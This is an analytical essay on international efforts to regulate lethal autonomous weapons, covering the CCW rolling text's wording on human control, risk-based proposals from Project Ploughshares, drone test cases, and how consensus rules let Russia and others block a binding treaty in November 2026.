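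Under the requirements, commanders should also limit which types of target a weapon can attack on its own, where, for how long and how many times. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning during use. States should test the weapons in realistic conditions, train the operators and guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.

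An earlier draft, from November 2024, came closer to the Ploughshares scheme. According to Digital Watch, it prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the December text called for such control without making clear that states should ban systems that lack it. A ban could apply to building and selling a weapon, whereas a duty of control may matter only once someone uses it.

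None of the prohibitions covers weapons that target people as such. They follow existing law, which lets armies attack enemy soldiers, so a machine designed to target soldiers would be legal unless it failed some other test. Human Rights Watch wanted the ban widened to cover such machines. Bonnie Docherty made the request on 1 September 2026 in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but said the change could wait until states were negotiating a treaty. The ICRC similarly proposed prohibiting weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that echoes the CCW's protocol on mines, but it called the existing draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

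### Control, judgement and one adjective

The draft's wording on human control changed repeatedly. In March 2025 it used the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (Varella, 2025) described the debate over this phrase as one of the group's most in-depth in recent years. By December the draft put "judgment" before "control". In March 2026 the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought this was too weak to protect civilians, according to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026). In September the group settled on "control and human judgement".

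With the adjective moved, "human" applies only to "judgement", so a software limit on where a drone may fly could count as control. Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase could easily be read as requiring continuous supervision. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Docherty had asked the group to link "human" to both "judgement" and "control".

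The ICRC was less worried about this than about whether the specific measures, such as limits on targets and area, were compulsory. It told the group that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. It said all the specific measures were a minimum. The states had agreed on a phrase but still disagreed about what it obliged them to do. Canada said the measures were not cumulative obligations. A week after the group had adopted its report, Russia said that states should choose their own forms of control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

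The adopted text is weaker than the draft in other ways too. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version drops references to design and development, to ethics, and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The language on predictability had disappeared in December but returned in the July draft. The final text is not law, and in November the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

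### The Spiderweb drone

The drones in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid of June 2025, are a useful test of the three schemes because they are close to the boundary. In a Winter 2025 essay for Project Ploughshares, Marijan calls their ability to finish an attack alone "terminal guidance". In one possible case, an operator has locked a drone onto a bomber parked at an air base, and jamming then cuts the link.

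Under the ICRC's scheme, the drone might not count as an autonomous weapon, since a person selected the target. If it does, it would probably still be legal, because the target, a bomber, is military by nature and in a known location, and the drone acts alone only for the last part of the flight.

The Ploughshares scheme is harder to apply. The drone isn't anti-personnel, and the operator understood what the attack would do, which fits Marijan's description of meaningful control. At a remote air base the danger to civilians is small, so the drone might be low or moderate risk and need only "clear" control. If the target were a military lorry in a city, the same drone would presumably be high risk, and its user would have to show control "in time and space". The jammed drone would meet that requirement if choosing the time and place beforehand is enough, but the submission would ban it if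 the user must be able to call off the attack until the moment of impact.

Marijan's high-risk category also has no obvious place for the risk of nuclear escalation. The air bases house bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so attacking them could be dangerous far beyond the bases. Her essay does urge states to oppose activities that might destabilise whole regions, but the high-risk category is about harm to civilians and the environment.

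The first difficulty with the rolling text is how it defines a lethal autonomous weapon. In 2025 some states argued that a weapon should count only if it did all three of identifying, selecting and engaging targets by itself. Others warned that this would exclude a range of systems. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the December draft restored "identify" alongside "select" and "engage", and added a paragraph meant to keep the scope from narrowing. Under that paragraph, a weapon can still count even if a person has set the parameters of its targets.

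The chair interpreted the definition in more detail on 4 September 2026, in a session transcribed by the United Nations. He distinguished targets that people have picked, such as one specific formation, from a class of targets within which the machine chooses. Only the second clearly makes the weapon autonomous. By that interpretation, a drone told to find any bomber at the base meets the definition, while a drone locked onto one bomber probably does not.

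But the chair also said that the definition depends on what a system is *capable* of doing. If the software in the first drone could have chosen a bomber by itself, the drone may count as autonomous even though a person made the choice that day. Marijan's essay doesn't describe the software in enough detail to settle this. What counts as choosing is also unclear. A drone that loses sight of its bomber behind smoke and then locks onto the aircraft parked next to it has arguably selected a new target, although nobody designed it to. The legal scholar Aurel Sari has written a working paper, Sari (2026), on what selecting a target means.

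Even if the drone meets the definition, the December text would not prohibit this attack. It says that operators should be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon should have a self-destruct or similar mechanism, so a timer might be enough.

All three schemes would therefore probably allow an attack like Spiderweb. They differ more over the Zaporizhzhia drone, which its operators had sent to find propane tanks. The drone selected a target within that class, so it is autonomous on the chair's reading. A ban on weapons that target people would not have covered it. Ploughshares would presumably class it as high risk, and would ban it unless limits set before launch counted as control. The rolling text forbids attacks on civilian objects, but Russia could have claimed that the fuel served the Ukrainian army. The ICRC would limit targets to objects that are military by nature,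 which would have ruled out the attack even if the fuel did serve the army. The ICRC says earlier drafts contained this limit, and in August 2026 it was asking states to restore it.

### Who assigns the category

Neither Ploughshares text says who would decide whether a weapon is high or low risk. If each government classified its own weapons, as governments now do their own legal reviews, it would have an obvious reason to choose a lower-risk category. A committee of states could classify them instead, but armies would have to show it what their weapons can do.

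Experts might not agree on the categories even with full information. In January 2024 Bruun brought 22 of them to Stockholm, including military lawyers and government advisers, to discuss two imaginary loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to attack. One was for use against armoured vehicles and the other against people. The participants agreed that the weapons must comply with humanitarian law and that someone must be accountable for violations. They disagreed about which targets and surroundings were acceptable, and about some ways of processing data. Nobody could quote the participants by name, so they had little reason to posture, although a two-day meeting of invited experts is different from a negotiation.

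The exercise also shows why it is hard to give a weapon a permanent category. Bruun explains that states struggle to set limits in the abstract because so much depends on the system and where an army uses it. Marijan writes that earlier arms-control agreements used a risk approach effectively, but she doesn't name any. The precedents that Bruun describes in an article for the ICRC's blog base their bans on a weapon's physical features, functions, effects or uses. Classing a weapon as "moderate risk" requires a judgement about circumstances, whereas an inspector can look for a physical feature, such as the plastic in a mine that a detector would miss.

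Bruun suggests building both tiers around whether the user can reasonably anticipate and control what the weapon does. The submission's control test is already close to this, and the scheme might work better without the risk categories. The categories are meant to make the rules stricter where the danger to civilians is greater, but a requirement for "context-appropriate" control could do the same without labelling each weapon by risk.

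Software updates make the labels even less reliable. Marijan recognises that a few lines of code could make a drone more autonomous, and the submission says a treaty must be "future-proofed", but neither text explains when a state would have to reclassify a weapon. If an update let the Spiderweb drone choose another bomber after losing the first, the drone would fall within the chair's definition even though it looked the same. The December rolling text asks states to review changes that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets, but the state that wrote the update would decide whether its impact was significant.

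EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, discusses a further problem: networks of sensors, analytical software and weapons that share data, in which different components identify targets and fire as circumstances change. Under the final definition, a weapon and other components "operating together" can form an autonomous weapon. Sari concludes that it is not always possible to say in advance which combination qualifies. Some decision-support software might become part of an autonomous weapon this way, although it never fires anything itself.

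### Checking compliance

An inspector could not tell from the outside of a drone whether a person chooses its targets. The inspector would need access to its software, and probably tests as well, and the manufacturer could change the software the next day. Turkey put on record in September that nothing in the GGE's report should require states to share source code or training data. The December text encouraged states to exchange information about their legal reviews, but only voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The final text dropped traceability, which is regrettable partly because it might have helped investigators reconstruct an attack.

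Forensic analysis can provide some evidence, as it did with the Zaporizhzhia drone, which had no link to an operator. A drone like those in Spiderweb has a link but may lose it, so investigators would also need to know who chose the target and when. The wreckage might not show this.

A treaty could still be worthwhile despite these difficulties. The CCW has no inspectors for its other protocols either, and states thought it worth banning blinding lasers anyway. But the difficulties are a reason to prefer rules that require fewer judgements. A ban on weapons that target people would still depend on software that outsiders cannot see, but an investigator would only have to show what the weapon was programmed to target. Under the Ploughshares categories, the investigator would also have to show that the owner had assessed the risk wrongly.

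## How the consensus rule has held back a treaty

States can add rules on any weapon to the CCW only if none of its 128 parties objects. A 2005 UN legal opinion, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A government that dislikes a decision can let it through by staying silent or block it by objecting, even if the other 127 parties support it.

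A single state can block the talks at several points. A meeting has to adopt its agenda by consensus before it can formally begin, so one objection can stop the discussion on the first morning. The final report also needs consensus, and a state can hold up the whole document over a single word. The GGE needs a new mandate whenever the old one runs out, and the talks lapse if the parties can't agree on one. That suits a government that never wanted a treaty, so governments that do want one have a strong reason to accept whatever wording remains after the objections.

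### What Marijan thinks went wrong

In *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, her Winter 2025 essay for Project Ploughshares, Marijan writes that the consensus rule has in effect "handed every delegation a veto". In her account, major military powers such as Russia have used that veto enthusiastically, while others have "quietly welcomed the cover". These other governments can avoid opposing a popular proposal themselves because they know Russia will oppose it.

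But Marijan blames governments more than the consensus rule, arguing that they understood the dangers and lacked "the political will, and perhaps the imagination" to act on them. If the rule is the main obstacle, the states that want a treaty can write one in a forum that decides by vote. But if the military powers don't want to be bound, they would not join it.

Her opinion of the CCW fluctuated. In July 2019 she was already complaining about stalled talks, but she sounded more hopeful in the CDA Institute interview, where she called progress slow but important, and in the Winter 2021 essay. By her late 2025 essay she had all but given up on the forum, though she still credited it as an "incubator" for the two-tier approach. She doesn't explain in that essay what changed her mind, but a failed Review Conference and a year of Russian obstruction had come in between, and either could explain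 the change.

### The Sixth Review Conference, December 2021

The GGE finished its work in 2021 without agreeing on any recommendations. At the Review Conference the following week, the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than 100 states, spoke of an "urgent need" for a binding instrument. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one.

The parties settled on telling the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". They gave it ten days of meetings in 2022 (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). Switzerland and fifteen other states complained that governments should invoke consensus "responsibly and seldom". Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they were willing to look for a route outside the convention.

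This mostly fits Marijan's diagnosis, but the cover Russia gave other opponents wasn't very important here. Four governments opposed a binding protocol, and according to Klare, both Russia and the United States argued for a code of conduct instead. The proposal would probably have failed even if Russia had stayed silent.

### Russia's objections in 2022

The group next met on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions prevented its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The dispute took up two of the meeting's five days before the chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, moved the meeting into an informal format. Informal meetings don't need an agreed agenda, but they have no official standing.

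The change also ended the recording and live streaming. Campaigners asked for the streaming to continue and Damico supported them, but Russia blocked that too, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022).

In July the group argued about how its report should describe the March talks. Russia wanted to record that nobody had objected to the informal format. Russia and India also tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft, and interrupted one of them. Canada, the United States and many others defended the speaker, and the chair let the organisation continue. When Germany proposed twenty days of meetings for 2023, most states agreed, but Russia and a few others did not.

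This episode shows the veto more plainly than any other, but it is weaker evidence that the veto prevented a treaty. Russia's complaint in March was about sanctions, and Russia could have made it in any forum that worked by consensus. The United States also opposed a treaty, but it disagreed with Russia on whether campaigners could speak.

The written proposals show that states would have disagreed even without Russia. One came from Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and another from a group of mostly Latin American states. Stop Killer Robots found considerable overlap between them, including on limits to where and for how long a weapon operates, but the first group wanted non-binding principles and the second wanted legally binding rules.

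### How support grew before the Seventh Review Conference

In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the end of the March 2026 session, there were more than 70 such states, according to Martin's *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*. Varella reported that a group of African states had joined that week.

Stop Killer Robots' briefing for governments, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the total. It also counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, a larger figure because it includes states outside the CCW and doesn't depend on their accepting any particular draft. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots published another count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

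In October, fifty states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy, asked for a strict mandate to negotiate. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

### Five days in November 2026

Reaching Critical Will noted before the conference that it seemed hard to find a delegation willing to chair it, and was not surprised after the procedural fights at earlier meetings. A Swiss ambassador eventually took the job.

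The next procedural dispute was about observers. Diplomats expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak, especially the European Union's right to do so, Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates again continued informally, this time without the observers.

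The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts.

Most of the bargaining was over one sentence of the mandate. The sequence below comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

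| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
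| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by 3:30. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The meetings were closed, so parts of this account depend on what delegates told him. The account is consistent with a draft that Reuters saw on Friday, which asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

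The supporters gave way because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country was one of seven that had proposed negotiations. The GGE's old mandate had ended, so without a new text the CCW would have had no talks on the subject, an outcome Russia could accept more easily than Brazil could.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The parties have made some progress: in 2021 they asked for "possible measures", and now they have asked for an instrument, with a report due in 2028. But they have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and any party can object when that question comes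 up again.

Marijan does not appear to have published a response. The campaign called the outcome a "watered-down mandate", which is close to what one would expect from her 2025 essay.

### The rule or the will

The events of November support what Marijan wrote about Russia. Her remark about quiet cover doesn't fit the United States well, since it made its own proposal and argued for it. The remark may fit some of the other states that the EU diplomats named, though anonymous diplomats from the opposing camp are not the most reliable sources on this.

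The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are a better test of the two explanations, because no country can veto their voluntary declarations. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the declaration from Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries taking part in the next summit, in Spain, signed its declaration, according to Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined.

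The main military powers stayed away from the declaration even though it created no legal duties and no single state could block it. This supports Marijan's view that a lack of political will is the deeper problem. The consensus rule explains why a large majority of states still has no protocol, but not why the states with the most advanced weapons won't accept limits on them.

Supporters of a treaty may also lack will, which Marijan discusses less. They have been free to start negotiations elsewhere since 2021, and three of them said at the time that they might. Five years later they were still negotiating in Geneva, where they accepted a text that none of them had wanted.

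### Three ways around a veto

Marijan doesn't say which other forum would be best. Within the UN, the General Assembly is the obvious candidate because it decides by vote. In 2016, 123 states voted there to hold a conference on banning nuclear weapons. The conference adopted a treaty the following July, with one vote against and one abstention. Under the CCW's practice of consensus, the one vote against would have blocked it.

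Marijan describes the Assembly as more flexible than the CCW, but says it mainly provides "moral and political pressure". She found its 2025 resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI more muted than the previous year's. She also doubts that the UN's human rights bodies could do much, because defence ministries "own" the agenda. That worry applies to the Assembly too, since the nuclear-armed states stayed away from its 2017 negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban.

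The second route is a treaty outside the UN, and it has worked twice after the CCW failed. In 1996, after the CCW's parties agreed only on a weak protocol on landmines, Canada invited 75 states to Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to come back by the end of 1997 to sign a ban, and 121 states did. Ten years later, a CCW Review Conference refused to negotiate on cluster munitions. On the conference's last day, Norway announced that it would start a separate process, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

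Marijan mistakenly refers to a CCW protocol on cluster munitions, and so misses an example of the consensus rule holding back a treaty. States went outside the CCW to deal with these weapons after objections from a few had blocked a protocol.

Both processes allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, though neither needed a vote to adopt its treaty. They also limited full participation in the negotiations to governments that had signed a declaration committing them to the goal. Other governments could observe.

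Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that no member of the cluster munitions treaty had used the weapons since its adoption, and that many countries outside it were phasing them out. But China, Russia and the United States have joined neither that treaty nor the one banning landmines. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they border Russia or its ally Belarus and wanted the option of using mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join could lose members for the same reason.

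The third route stays within the CCW. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN secretary-general then asks the other parties whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority agrees, which now means 65 parties, the conference goes ahead even if Russia objects, and every state in the world may attend.

Russia might still be able to prevent a result. Under Article 8, a conference on new protocols adopts them in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia would surely point this out. Supporters could answer that a new conference sets its own rules, and that the general law of treaties provides for a two-thirds vote at conferences unless the participants choose otherwise. The question seems to be open, and states would have to settle it before they discussed any weapons.

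The majority is also thin, since the campaign's 66 parties are only one more than the minimum. Losing two would end it unless others took their place. A government willing to negotiate on the rolling text may be less willing to force a conference on the United States.

### Reasons to stay

The argument for consensus is that it keeps the military powers in the talks. A protocol that Russia, Israel and the United States accepted would restrain the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons, and even a modest one might save more lives than a strict treaty among states that don't build them. The CCW's members have adopted a protocol by consensus before, on blinding lasers.

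I find this persuasive only if those powers would consider agreeing to something. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who said at a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations prioritized human control, and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI, writing in Transformer before the conference, thought the "ban or bust" framing was part of the problem. He and a colleague had found in their research that officials were weighing many more options than their governments' public statements suggested. Some wanted wholesale change and feared that a modest result would close off a better one later. Others saw political declarations or guidance on existing law as useful steps. Short speaking slots and confidential instructions hid this range of views, so states might have had more in common than they realised.

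The November conference partly tested this. By Friday night delegates had tried a framework protocol, a hybrid and an instrument of undecided status, roughly the range of options Blanchard wanted them to explore, but Russia still refused to negotiate. An incrementalist could still reasonably count the final mandate as a step forward, since work on an instrument will continue and a protocol remains possible.

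Michael Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in February 2026 that talks on military AI dwell on risks and constraints while armies hurry to adopt it, and warned that negotiations could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". Marijan similarly says that the technology isn't waiting "for diplomats to agree on commas". She concludes that states should act sooner. The same observation could equally support asking for less, or involving more of the people who buy and operate the weapons, since an agreement would be little better than the talks if armies ignored it.

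### Advice to Canada

Marijan ends her essay by advising Canada and other middle powers to help "translate broad principles into practical commitments". She thinks they are well placed because they have fewer vested interests in AI-enabled warfare and a history of bridging divides.

Canada's recent record offers her little support. Its foreign minister was instructed in 2019 to support a ban, but in March 2022 Canada put its name to the American-led paper on non-binding principles. Martin describes its position since then as "studied ambiguity". Canada has submitted serious working papers, including one on algorithmic bias, but it has avoided concrete support for negotiating binding rules and has not meaningfully limited its own forces' use of AI. It was not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations in 2026.

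Martin wants Canada to take a side and back negotiations on the rolling text, which he considers already close to Canada's stated views. Hiebert wants middle powers to agree on a code of conduct among themselves and keep it ready for when the military powers see its value. Marijan's advice could be consistent with either proposal.

Marijan's emphasis on bridging divides does not fit well with how Canada achieved its greatest success in disarmament. In 1996 Canada restricted full participation in its Ottawa conference to governments that had already endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban on landmines. By contrast, Brazil and its partners spent the last night in November seeking a compromise with Russia, and gave up most of their text in the process.
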